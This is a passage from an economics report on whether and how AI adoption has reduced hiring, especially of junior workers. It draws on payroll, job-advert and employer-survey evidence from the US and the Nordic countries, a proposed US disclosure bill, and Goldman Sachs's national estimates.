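The timing is hard to explain. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, only about 30 firms a month had posted their first AI advert, so roughly 95% of the firms counted as adopters had not yet adopted by this measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers slowed hiring because they expected AI to do more soon, and not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. They cannot test this with their data. If employers expected too much of AI, some of the jobs they held back may still open.

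A second version of the analysis lines firms up by the date of their first AI advert. Junior employment is flat for the eight quarters before that date, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption matters, because firms adopted at different times and the effects of an economy-wide shock would not line up with each firm's adoption date.

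Adopters could still differ from other firms in ways that explain the decline. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. Three checks are evidence against the obvious alternative explanations. The decline is still about 9% after adjusting for trends in each industry, separately for juniors and seniors. Between 2015 and 2021, surprise changes in interest rates did not affect junior employment more at adopters than at other firms. Total job adverts at adopters also fell from early 2023, which would be odd if the firms had turned to AI because they could not find enough juniors.

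The measure also misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to set it up, so those firms end up in the comparison group. If AI has also reduced their junior hiring, the true effect is larger than 9%.

### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

Swedish researchers used dates to separate AI from interest rates, which their central bank first raised in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used 4.6 million adverts from the country's largest recruitment site to see which date the decline followed:

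log(adverts) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, after the rate rise) + β₂ × (exposed, after ChatGPT)

The two coefficients measure the extra decline in job adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations. β₁ is estimated at −0.127, or about 12% fewer adverts after the rate rise. β₂ is estimated at −0.062, or a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, which is within sampling error of zero. Most of the extra decline therefore began before ChatGPT. However, the timing shifted towards the ChatGPT period when the researchers replaced their Swedish exposure index with Eloundou's scores, so the conclusion about timing depends partly on the choice of exposure measure.

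Lodefalk and colleagues used records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare exposed and less exposed occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment in the exposed occupations was down 5.5% for workers aged 22–25 and 4.9% for those aged 26–30, and up 1.3% for workers over 50. The decline for the youngest group is far smaller than the American 19%, but the Swedish estimate covers a year less and removes all differences between employers, so the two do not measure the same thing.

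These results also fail the usual check for earlier trends, because the age groups were already diverging before 2022 by about as much as the average change afterwards. In the two youngest groups, though, employment in exposed jobs had been rising relative to the rest, and it fell sharply only in 2024 and 2025. That timing fits the spread of AI tools through workplaces, but it is too late to fit the rise in interest rates easily.

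Swedish employers also adjusted through hiring, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Among workers aged 22–25, the change in separations was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. Swedish law generally gives longer-serving staff more protection from dismissal, so employers who need fewer juniors have a strong reason to leave vacated posts empty instead of dismissing people.

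Finland is the main counterexample. Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found no effect of AI on young people's employment there, and Lodefalk and colleagues note that this held even when the Finnish researchers compared occupations within the same employer. Much the same design has thus led to different results in two neighbouring countries with good population records.

The Danish result, that chatbot users' pay and hours moved in line with those of non-users, is easier to reconcile with the other findings. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who had jobs, so their sample left out graduates who had not been hired.

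### Job advertisements as planned posts

A job advert is the closest thing to a public record of an employer's plan to fill a post, and it can show how much experience the employer wants. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, examined the share of job adverts that were for entry-level posts. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy.

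The change is modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 of every 100 adverts, they would now make up between 18.4 and 19.4. The average includes the latest year, so comparing against it understates the fall. If every year counts equally, the share would be roughly 4% to 10% below the average of the earlier years alone.

A share also cannot show how many posts are missing. It would fall if employers planned more senior posts and just as many junior ones, and it would stay the same if they cut both in the same proportion. Counts, however, include the effects of any general slowdown. Revelio Labs reported in August 2025 that there were over 100,000 fewer adverts a month for entry-level graduate jobs than in January 2023, a fall of more than 35%. Demand for other workers had fallen too, so only part of that drop is specific to entry-level jobs, and AI is only one possible cause of that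 part.

Some adverts are not for an open job. Employers may want to collect applications for later, or may leave an advert up after filling the post. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton in which generative AI led employers to write more adverts with less intention of hiring. If AI makes adverts easier to write while reducing the number of jobs, counting adverts will understate the loss.

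One advert can also cover many posts. Figures from Lodefalk and colleagues show how much this matters for comparisons by exposure:

| Swedish occupations by AI exposure | Average adverts a month per occupation | Average vacancies a month per occupation | Vacancies per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed quarter | 99.5 | 256.6 | 2.6 |
| Second quarter | 197.6 | 428.7 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter | 199.7 | 308.3 | 1.5 |
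| Most exposed quarter | 181.3 | 258.9 | 1.4 |

The most exposed occupations have almost twice as many job adverts as the least exposed, but about the same number of vacancies. An employer that used to seek four trainees with one advert and now seeks two is opening two fewer posts, yet the number of adverts has not changed. In less exposed work, where group recruitment is common, a general slowdown could therefore leave adverts steady while vacancies fall. Comparing adverts would then make the exposed occupations look worse, relative to the less exposed, than they are.

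Recruitment agencies add a further distortion because they advertise for other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped the 1% of firms with the most adverts per hire because many were agencies.

Job adverts also don't show who is hired. In Sweden, adverts for exposed occupations fell only slightly after ChatGPT, yet young people's share of exposed jobs shrank. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that employers may advertise about as many vacancies as before but hire juniors for fewer of them. If so, the jobs still exist, but other people get them instead of young workers.

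### Whether start-ups begin with fewer staff

If AI lets a company start with six people instead of ten, it prevents four jobs that no employer ever planned, advertised or left empty. The studies of existing firms are likely to miss these jobs. The main payroll sample includes only firms that ADP observed every month since January 2021, and the résumé study includes only firms with at least 20 new positions after that date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but the ADP records they used include few very small firms of any age.

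There is little direct evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two 2026 working papers, one by Abhinav Gupta and co-authors and one by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, which suggest that start-ups built around AI have smaller teams than other start-ups and employ more technical and more senior people. These companies are a small and unusual share of new businesses. Their smaller teams also do not by themselves show that AI replaced anyone, because founders who choose to build an AI product may differ from others in how much money they raise and what staff they need.

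The number of new firms matters as well as their size:

jobs at new firms = number of new firms × average starting staff

Suppose 1,000 firms start each year with an average of five people. If AI cuts the average to four, 1,000 jobs are missing. But if cheaper software also lets 1,250 firms start instead of 1,000, the total is 5,000 again. Applications to start a business in the United States have been well above their pre-pandemic level, though many applicants never hire anyone, and the rise began before ChatGPT. To estimate the jobs missing at start-ups, researchers would need the starting size of ordinary new firms before and after AI tools spread, and the change in the number of those firms.

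## Asking employers which positions they did not fill

Usually only the employer knows about a position that it planned and then dropped, so researchers can learn directly from a survey of employers what they can only infer from payroll comparisons. But employers cannot report positions they never considered. For example, a founder may never have thought of hiring a bigger team.

### What an employer can and cannot know

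A finance chief usually knows how many posts last year's budget allowed, how many people left and which posts are vacant, but will find it harder to say what the firm would have done without AI. Managers lower down make many of these decisions. For example, a team leader whose staff are coping may not ask for a sixth analyst, so the post never reaches the budget and head office never cancels it.

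The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes a May survey of businesses in and around Missouri. An accounting firm reported that AI had raised its output capacity by 30% to 40% and reduced its need for a planned staff expansion. This is nearly a direct report of unopened posts, because the firm had already planned to hire. A professional services firm said that AI had supported 35% revenue growth in a year without extra staff. Without AI, that firm would not necessarily have hired a third more people, because its revenue might have grown less.

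Some employers don't know how much AI they use. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that workers may not notice AI embedded in specialised software. A Texas lender told the Dallas Fed that much of its AI came through vendors and that employees were only beginning to realise it.

### What existing surveys ask

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York comes closest to asking about prevented jobs. Every August it asks firms in its region whether AI has changed their workforce over the past six months. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 15% of service firms that use AI said they had hired fewer workers than they would have without it, 4% had laid people off, and 13% had hired more. No manufacturers reported layoffs, and a few reported hiring fewer people.

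These results come from small numbers of firms. The New York Fed's *Business Leaders Survey* (2026) had 206 respondents that month, and 61% of service firms used AI. If all 206 answered the AI questions, about 19 firms had hired fewer people and about five had laid people off. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 9% to 21% for the share of AI-using service firms that had hired fewer people. The New York Fed's *Empire State Manufacturing Survey* (2026) had 97 respondents.

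A year earlier, 12% of AI-using service firms had hired fewer people and 1% had laid people off, according to the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance. But the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61%, so the share of all service firms reporting reduced hiring rose from about 5% to about 9%.

Firms' forecasts are less reliable than their reports. In 2024, about 13% of service firms expected AI layoffs, and about the same share did in 2025, but only 1% and then 4% reported any the following August. This comparison slightly exaggerates the error, because a forecast made in August runs to February, while the next survey covers only the months since February.

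The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) combines layoffs and missing hires in one question. In May, 313 Texas executives answered the survey, and the 203 whose firms used AI said how it had affected employment "on net". About 10% said it had decreased their need for workers, 1% said it had increased it, and 76% saw no impact. One wholesaler commented that it did not see AI as a replacement for staff, but aimed to make employees more productive so that it would not need to add staff as quickly as it grew. That describes jobs that were never opened, but the firm could reasonably have ticked "has not impacted our need for workers". Another said AI might delay adding workers, which would make the missing jobs temporary.

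The largest survey is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (BTOS, 2025). Its AI supplement asks firms whether AI increased, decreased or did not change their "total employment" in the last six months. No question covers hires that a firm decided not to make. Suppose the example firm from earlier sections has 1,000 people but would have grown to 1,030 without AI. A manager comparing today with six months ago will answer "did not change", while one comparing today with a world without AI will answer "decreased".

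Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 117,000 businesses responded during the latest supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. According to the abstract, only 2% of firms reported that AI had decreased their employment. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report a decrease. This is only a correlation, since those firms may differ in other ways.

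The bureau may soon ask a better question. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of the official notice, describes a proposal to add a regular question about AI's effect on new employees. Only businesses that report using AI would see it, so there would be no comparison group. The question would also miss firms that don't use AI but stopped hiring after losing customers to a rival that does.

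Surveys of senior executives mostly ask what they expect to happen. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives in March how they expected AI to affect their "hiring levels" over the next 12 months. On average, they expected a reduction of 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for workers without. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that over 90% of executives in four countries saw no effect of AI on employment in the past three years.

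The number of jobs those percentages represent depends on whether they refer to hires or to posts. For the example firm, 1.1% of its 150 planned hires is less than two jobs, while 1.1% of its 1,030 planned posts is about 11. Barrero and colleagues write of both reduced hiring and reduced demand for workers. They also consider their estimates too pessimistic about employment, because the executives' answers cannot account for firms that do not exist yet or for the extra demand that higher productivity will create.

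Finance chiefs seem able to distinguish hiring for new positions from hiring replacements. In the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025), over half of respondents said their firms were hiring replacements and 40% said they were hiring for new positions. A later round with 473 respondents also found more hiring for replacement than for new positions (Fuqua School of Business, *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty*, 2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 executives about AI directly and found that companies expected small near-term declines in employment (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical posts, and smaller ones to add technical posts.

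| Survey | Date | Respondents | What the question covers | Fewer hires or less need for staff | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, service firms | August 2026 | 206 firms, about 126 of them using AI | Past six months | 15% of AI users | 4% of AI users |
| Dallas Fed | May 2026 | 203 firms using AI | Net effect so far | 10% of AI users | Not separate |
| St. Louis Fed | May 2026 | Firms in parts of seven states | Next 12 months | Nearly 20% expect slight reductions | Not separate |
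| Census Bureau | November 2025 to February 2026 | About 117,000 firms | Total employment, past six months | 2% of firms report a decrease | Not separate |
| Barrero and colleagues | March 2026 | US executives | Hiring levels, next 12 months | 0.8% lower for graduates, 1.1% for others | Not covered |

Only the New York figures separate missing hires from layoffs, and in them missing hires are almost four times as common. Human resources executives also see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. In Britain, fewer than 10% of firms have cut headcount because of AI, according to official figures reported in ITPro's *UK firms are automating roles*, but a question about headcount has the same weakness as the American one.

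Except for the executives' percentages, all these results are shares of firms, not numbers of jobs. Each of the 19 or so New York firms that hired fewer people may have left one position unfilled or a hundred.

### Laws that would require an answer

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced on November 5, 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they laid off, hired and were retraining because of AI. They would also have to report positions "occupied at any point during the prior quarter" that they had decided not to fill, substantially because of AI replacing or automating the work. Reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide which private companies to include.

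The bill therefore covers unrefilled posts but not unopened ones. If the example firm replaced every leaver and added nobody, it would report no unfilled positions, even though it never opened 30 planned posts. If it left 20 vacated posts empty instead of refilling them, it would report only those 20. Employment lawyers at the Workplace Privacy Report (2025) also read the clause as covering previously occupied positions that a company decided not to refill. The bill does let the department ask for "any other information" on AI's effects on jobs, so officials could add unopened posts later.

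The clause on unfilled positions has problems of its own:

- **Late decisions.** If an analyst leaves in March and the employer decides in August that AI can do the work, the report for the third quarter covers only positions that someone held in the second. This one had been empty since March, so the employer would not have to count it.
- **Double counting over time.** If the analyst leaves in January, the position was occupied in both the fourth quarter and the first. Unless the department counts only decisions made during the quarter, two successive reports could include it.
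- **Overlap with layoffs.** The clause doesn't exclude positions whose holders the employer dismissed. If the firm dismissed 10 people and left their posts and 20 others empty, it could report 10 layoffs and 30 unfilled positions, and a reader who added them up would get 40 instead of 30.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. As of March 2026, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, listed no action after the bill's introduction. Representative Steven Horsford's version, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is a draft dated April 30 with the same clause.

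Since 2025, New York State has asked employers filing WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs, whether technological innovation or automation contributed. But only employers planning a large enough layoff have to file. The example firm dismisses ten people at most, so it would never have to answer, however many posts it did not open.

### A model questionnaire

A better survey would ask for numbers before reasons, and would bring up AI as late as possible so that the topic does not steer the answers. It might look like this:

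1. How many people did this business employ on September 30, 2025, and how many did it employ on September 30, 2026?
2. In September 2025, how many people did it plan to employ a year later? Was that number in an approved budget, in an informal plan or in neither?
3. During the year, how many people quit or retired, how many did the business dismiss, and how many did it hire?
4. How many planned new posts did it not open? How many of those does it still intend to open within a year?
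5. How many posts are empty because someone quit or retired and the business does not intend to replace them?
6. How many posts did it add that were not in the plan?
7. What were the main reasons for the dismissals and for the posts in questions 4 and 5? Rank up to three: weaker sales; wage or borrowing costs; too few suitable applicants; work moved abroad or to contractors; reorganisation or ordinary software; AI that already does the work; AI expected to do the work soon; money moved to AI spending; customers lost to a competitor that uses AI; another reason.
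8. Does the business use AI, and since when?

Each respondent should see the reasons in random order, since people tend to pick items near the top of a list. Four of the reasons involve AI because it can keep a job from being created even if no software does the work. Question 4 separates posts that the firm has delayed from those it has given up. Firms that do not use AI must answer the same questions, because firms miss their hiring plans every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

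### From answers to an estimate

Suppose two groups of firms, matched by industry and size, give these answers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Firms that use AI | Firms that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a year ago | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planned staff today | 103,000 | 102,000 |
| Planned posts not opened | 1,600 | 500 |
| Vacated posts left empty | 700 | 300 |
| Dismissals | 500 | 300 |
| Posts added outside the plan | 300 | 100 |
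| Actual staff today | 100,500 | 101,000 |
| Short of plan | 2,500 (2.5%) | 1,000 (1.0%) |

One estimate uses the reasons employers gave for not opening or refilling posts. The employers that use AI have 2,300 such posts. If they ranked an AI reason first for 900 of these and second or third for another 700, the estimate is 900 to 1,600 prevented jobs.

The other estimate ignores the reasons and compares the two groups:

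prevented jobs = staff a year ago × (shortfall of AI users − shortfall of other firms) − extra dismissals

That gives 100,000 × (2.5% − 1.0%) − 200, or 1,300 prevented jobs, after subtracting the 200 extra posts that AI users added outside their plans. The gross figure is 1,500.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be some evidence that their estimates are right. The first depends on managers knowing and admitting why a post is missing. The second assumes that, without AI, the firms using it would have missed their hiring plans by the same percentage as the other firms. That may be wrong, because the AI users planned to grow faster and ambitious plans may fail more often. If, in the years before they used AI, their shortfall had usually been 0.4 percentage points larger than the other firms', the second estimate would drop from 1,300 to 900. But if 100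 of the other firms' missing posts were due to competitors' AI, the comparison would understate the total by 100.

The questionnaire also detects only the jobs that AI prevented after the firm made its plan. If the example firm had already allowed for AI when it planned to stay at 1,000, it would meet its plan exactly and report no missing posts. Repeating the survey would not solve this, because more firms will allow for AI in their plans each year. Asking firms what they would have planned without AI would bring back the hypothetical question that the questionnaire is meant to avoid.

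### How the answers can go wrong

The New York Fed asks firms that use AI about changes due to AI, without offering weaker sales as an alternative explanation. A firm that slowed hiring for several reasons can truthfully say that AI was one, so researchers may attribute ordinary cuts to AI. They could measure how much this matters by randomly giving half the sample the direct question and the other half a list of reasons to rank.

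**Hiding AI's role.** A company may not want staff or customers to know that it is leaving posts empty because of AI. Confidentiality makes it easier to answer honestly. The law under which the Census Bureau runs BTOS forbids it to release answers in a way that identifies a business. The Senate bill would have the Labor Department publish the data behind its reports, and requires confidentiality procedures only for companies that are not publicly traded. A listed company would therefore have to expect journalists and unions to read its numbers.

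Managers often request more posts than they expect to get. Suppose 1,000 of the AI users' planned posts and 200 of the other firms' had no budget and never opened. Excluding them reduces the shortfalls to 1,500 and 800, and the estimate of prevented jobs from 1,300 to 500. Question 2 asks about an approved budget to exclude such requests, which may be the largest source of error in the whole exercise.

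A survey of employers has trouble counting jobs at firms that closed or never opened. BTOS lets a business report that it has ceased operation, but a closed firm has little reason to reply. If competitors with AI drove some firms out of business, a survey of the survivors understates the loss. It also misses every job at firms that AI made it possible to start, and that omission overstates the loss.

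A mandatory report would cover companies that ignore voluntary surveys, as nine in ten did with the last BTOS supplement. But the bill does not define "substantially due". A cautious legal department could attribute a lost post to a reorganisation in which AI only played a part, and report zero. A company that wants investors to see it as advanced in AI might interpret the phrase broadly. The answers would depend on each company's legal advice as well as its hiring.

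### Checking the answers against payroll records

Researchers can check some of these answers against employment records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* notes that the Census Bureau can link its surveys to the same businesses' records over time. If the firms that report reduced hiring did so, their headcounts should have grown more slowly than those of similar firms that reported no change. If their headcounts did not grow more slowly, the answers probably reflect attitudes to AI rather than changes in hiring.

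Checking vacated posts requires more detail. Nearly all American employers already send state unemployment insurance agencies a quarterly record of each worker's earnings, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends adding occupation and hours worked to these records. It recommends this over a suggestion from nine senators, led by Warner and Hawley, to collect occupations through JOLTS, a turnover survey that only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete each month.

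If the records included occupations, a researcher could look for posts that stayed empty. If an analyst leaves in the first quarter and the firm has hired no new analyst by the end of the third, the post counts as unrefilled. Suppose a group of firms reports 700 such posts and the records show 560. The firms may have filled the other 140 after all, or replaced the people who left under a different occupation code. Matching payroll job titles to official occupations is difficult, as the foundation acknowledges, so some disagreement would remain even if every firm answered honestly.

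Wage records only cover jobs that someone held, so they miss positions that a firm never opened. The best way to check for these is to compare a firm's later employment with the plans it reported beforehand. BTOS already collects a rough version of these plans by asking businesses, both those that use AI and those that don't, whether they expect to have more, fewer or the same number of employees in six months. Researchers could link the answers to later payroll records and test whether AI users fell short of their own forecasts more often than other firms. Because the answers give only a direction, the test would show how many firms fell short but not by how many jobs.

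## Turning separate gaps into a national net figure

An employer can report that it left 30 posts unopened, but it doesn't know what happened to the people it would have hired or the money it saved. Some of those people will have found work that would not otherwise have existed, and somebody will have spent or invested the savings. A national net figure has to include both effects, so it can be much smaller than the sum of the missing posts. It can even be negative, which would mean that AI has added jobs overall.

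### How other employers can make up for a missing post

The simplest way for one firm's gap to be offset is for another employer to hire the person. Suppose an analyst whom the 1,000-post firm would have hired goes to a hospital instead. If the hospital was about to give up its search for an analyst, the country has lost no job. But if the hospital would otherwise have hired a different applicant, that applicant is now without a post, and the country is still one job short.

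Lower prices can also create jobs. Suppose AI lets every firm in an industry do the same work with 10% fewer people, and competition makes them cut prices by 5%. If customers then buy 5% more, the industry needs 5.5% fewer people than before. Customers would have to buy about 11% more for employment to hold steady. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, argues in the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) that this can happen where AI helps workers. If customers buy no more, they have money left over, and spending it supports jobs in other industries.

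Finally, AI itself takes labour to build. Data centres need electricians and builders before any software inside them can replace an office worker.

### The lump-of-labour dispute

These effects are the basis of the lump-of-labour objection to counting prevented jobs. Autor and colleagues note that Schloss gave no explicit reason for rejecting the idea of a fixed amount of work, but economists have since supplied one. Whatever an employer saves on staff becomes lower prices for customers, higher profits for owners or higher pay for the remaining workers. They spend or invest the money, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. If total spending still falls short, the central bank can cut interest rates to raise it. On this view, the number of jobs in the long run depends on how many people want to work and how easily they find employers, and technology affects only which jobs they do. Even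 a complete list of the posts that AI prevented would then not show its effect on total employment.

The reply is that labour's share of that spending can fall, since

total pay = national income × labour's share

Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. AI raises income to 110 but lowers labour's share to 54%. Total pay falls 1%, from 60 to 59.4, although the country is 10% richer. If hourly pay stays the same, employers buy 1% fewer hours of work. If hourly pay falls instead, employment may hold steady.

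The extreme version of this argument is what the economist Daniel Susskind calls asymptotic task encroachment, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. Autor and colleagues point out that pay would then fall to the cost of a machine that could do the same work, which might be less than a person needs to live on. But labour's share has risen in some decades and fallen in others.

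The dispute over AI is therefore largely about how quickly new uses for labour appear. If they take ten years, AI could cause a net loss of jobs in 2026 and none in 2036.

### Why comparisons between groups cannot give a total

Comparisons of more and less exposed workers cannot settle the matter, because they measure only differences. Suppose two occupations each employ 100,000 people, and AI can do much of the work in one and little in the other. A researcher finds that employment in the exposed occupation has fallen 10 points relative to the other. At least three sets of effects fit that result:

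| Effect of AI on the exposed occupation | Effect of AI on the other occupation | Relative gap | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0% | 10 points | −10,000 |
| −5% | +5% | 10 points | 0 |
| −15% | −5% | 10 points | −20,000 |

The top row shows the usual reading, in which AI affects only the exposed occupation. In the middle row, workers and spending move to the other occupation, which grows by as much as the exposed one shrinks. The result in the bottom row could occur if office workers who cannot find jobs spend less in shops and restaurants, so employment falls there too.

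The same problem appears in a regression such as

employment growth = a + b × exposure + error

Researchers estimate the slope b by comparing occupations with different exposure to AI. Any effect that AI has equally on all occupations is included in the intercept a, along with the shared effects of interest rates, tariffs and everything else that changed at the time. Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. Treating b × exposure as the number of jobs lost nationally assumes that AI has no effect on an occupation with no exposure.

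Finding no gap between two occupations does not settle the total either, since a 5% loss in both would leave no gap. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) starts from the share of working hours that American adults spent using generative AI, which was between 4.1% and 6.3%. If the effect on each occupation is proportional to those hours, neither of the paper's two main estimates from the government's household survey rules out the possibility that the hours turned fully into lost employment.

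### Goldman Sachs's national estimate

Peng made the best-known attempt at a national total. In April 2026 she estimated that AI had cut US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. She combined a score for how much AI can displace workers in an occupation with an index of how much AI complements them, developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund. For example, customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers have less predictable tasks and often have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them.

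Peng then used a regression to estimate that substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added about 9,000 (Lichtenberg, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, 2026). Morgan Stanley ran a similar analysis and put the effect on unemployment at 0.1 percentage points at most (Axios, *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up*, 2026).

Goldman's two headline numbers are roughly consistent. A loss of 16,000 jobs a month is 192,000 a year, and 0.1 percentage points of the labour force is about 170,000 people. But this is a weak check, because the 0.1 is rounded and could represent anywhere from about 85,000 to 255,000 people.

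Because the estimate relies on differences between occupations, it misses effects that all occupations share, which is known as the missing-intercept problem. Peng acknowledges that it does not fully capture data-centre construction or demand from AI's gains in productivity and income, and concludes that the true effect was probably smaller. The true effect could also have been larger if uncertainty about AI made employers of all kinds postpone hiring.

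At the end of May, Goldman lowered its estimate from 16,000 jobs a month to about 11,000. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the decrease to data-centre construction, which was then adding about 9,000 jobs a month. But subtracting those jobs from 16,000 would give 7,000, so Goldman cannot simply have done that subtraction. In December Lichtenberg described the 11,000 as a drag in AI-affected industries, which suggests that it excludes construction. If the figure includes construction, AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. If not, the net loss was about 2,000.

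Either number is far too small to see in the monthly payroll figures, whose margin of error is more than 100,000. Goldman's Joseph Briggs later gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000, according to the Miami Herald.

### Jobs in data-centre construction

Goldman estimated in December that construction jobs exposed to data centres were 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in late May. If the method did not change, the increase was about 18,000 a month, more than any of the bank's estimates of the net monthly drag on jobs. If these figures are taken at face value, AI may have been adding jobs overall in the second half of 2026.

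But Goldman's 319,000 is an estimate of how far employment in these parts of construction has outgrown construction in general, so it too is a comparison between groups, not a headcount. If 1,000 electricians leave housebuilding for data centres, exposed construction gains 1,000 jobs and the rest of the industry loses 1,000. The estimate then rises by more than 1,000, although total employment has not changed.

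Most of these jobs will also end when the buildings are finished. The American Edge Project, an industry-backed advocacy group, expects the data-centre boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones.

### How Goldman's figures compare with the trend gaps

At Goldman's net estimate of 16,000 jobs a month, or 192,000 a year, AI would take almost eight years to prevent the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing, and more than 15 years to reach Levanon's 3 million. Levanon's gap was growing by about 0.9 million a year in early 2026, and Goldman's net estimate is about a fifth of that. The 25,000 jobs a month that Goldman attributes to substitution, before subtracting any gains, are about a third of that growth.

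A trend gap includes every cause of slow hiring in offices, while Goldman's estimate covers the whole economy but counts only changes that line up with its AI scores. Either most of the office gap has causes other than AI, or Goldman's method misses a large effect, perhaps one that affected both more and less exposed office jobs.

A large gap in one industry can also have little effect on the national total. According to Kelly Education's summary, a Goldman report from August found American call-centre employment 39% below its trend, but the bank still considered AI's effects limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

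### What happened when telephone operators disappeared

The replacement of telephone operators is one of the best historical tests of how far other work makes up for lost jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 American cities with up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of them had switched to dial telephones, usually all at once. Young, white, American-born women had held most of the operator jobs, and the number of them working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a switch. Operator jobs had made up about 2% of this group's employment. But most operators stayed only briefly, so the change may have removed a possible first job for 10% to 15% of young women in the peak years.

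Feigenbaum and Gross followed existing operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. They used genealogists' family trees to trace the many women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere, about a third below the usual rate. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, about 10% more had moved to a lower-paying occupation.

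Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. For every 100 of them in work, there were 1.5 fewer operators, 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. The share with a job hardly changed (+0.03 points, compared with a loss of 0.66 points in operator jobs). But the approximate 95% range runs from −0.8 to +0.9, so we cannot rule out from the employment rate alone that nothing replaced the lost jobs. The growth in restaurant and secretarial work is stronger evidence that other jobs replaced them.

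Cheaper telephone service does not explain the recovery. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dial, and dialling saved businesses less than an hour and a half per telephone a year. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. They suggest that doctors and lawyers may have already wanted stenographers but had to compete with the telephone company to hire young women.

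Employment did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression had hit hardest, and cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well. Because the study compares cities, it cannot detect a change that affected young women nationwide.

Its relevance to AI depends on what the people who are not hired could do instead. A young woman who could not become an operator could become a typist, because dial telephones did not automate typing. AI can do much of the work of call-centre staff, clerks and junior analysts, so the jobs they would most likely turn to may shrink at the same time.

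### What the current totals show

Irwin and Brown report that the economy outside white-collar work has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so total employment has grown by about 3.7 million despite the loss of 700,000 white-collar jobs. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

These totals limit how large the net loss can be. Since

employment = labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

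a net loss has to appear as higher unemployment or as a smaller labour force. The lowest American unemployment rate of the past half-century was 3.4%, in early 2023. If the economy could have stayed at 3.4% without AI, the most AI could have added to unemployment is 0.6 points, or about a million people. Anyone whom AI has led to stop looking for work would come on top of that. This is a generous ceiling, because so low a rate rarely lasts and other things have weakened hiring, including tariffs.

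The 4.4 million new jobs in other industries would show that the missing office workers had been absorbed only if those industries had grown faster than they would have without AI. Those industries employed roughly 123 million people in April 2023, so they have grown by about 1% a year. Total employment grew faster, by 1.5% a year, from 2015 to 2019.

Unemployment can also be low while hiring is weak if fewer people are looking for work. KPMG's *Hiring suffers a blow* (2026) described labor demand and supply as falling together. According to Goldman Sachs, Briggs names lower immigration as one of two shocks behind slower job growth since 2025.

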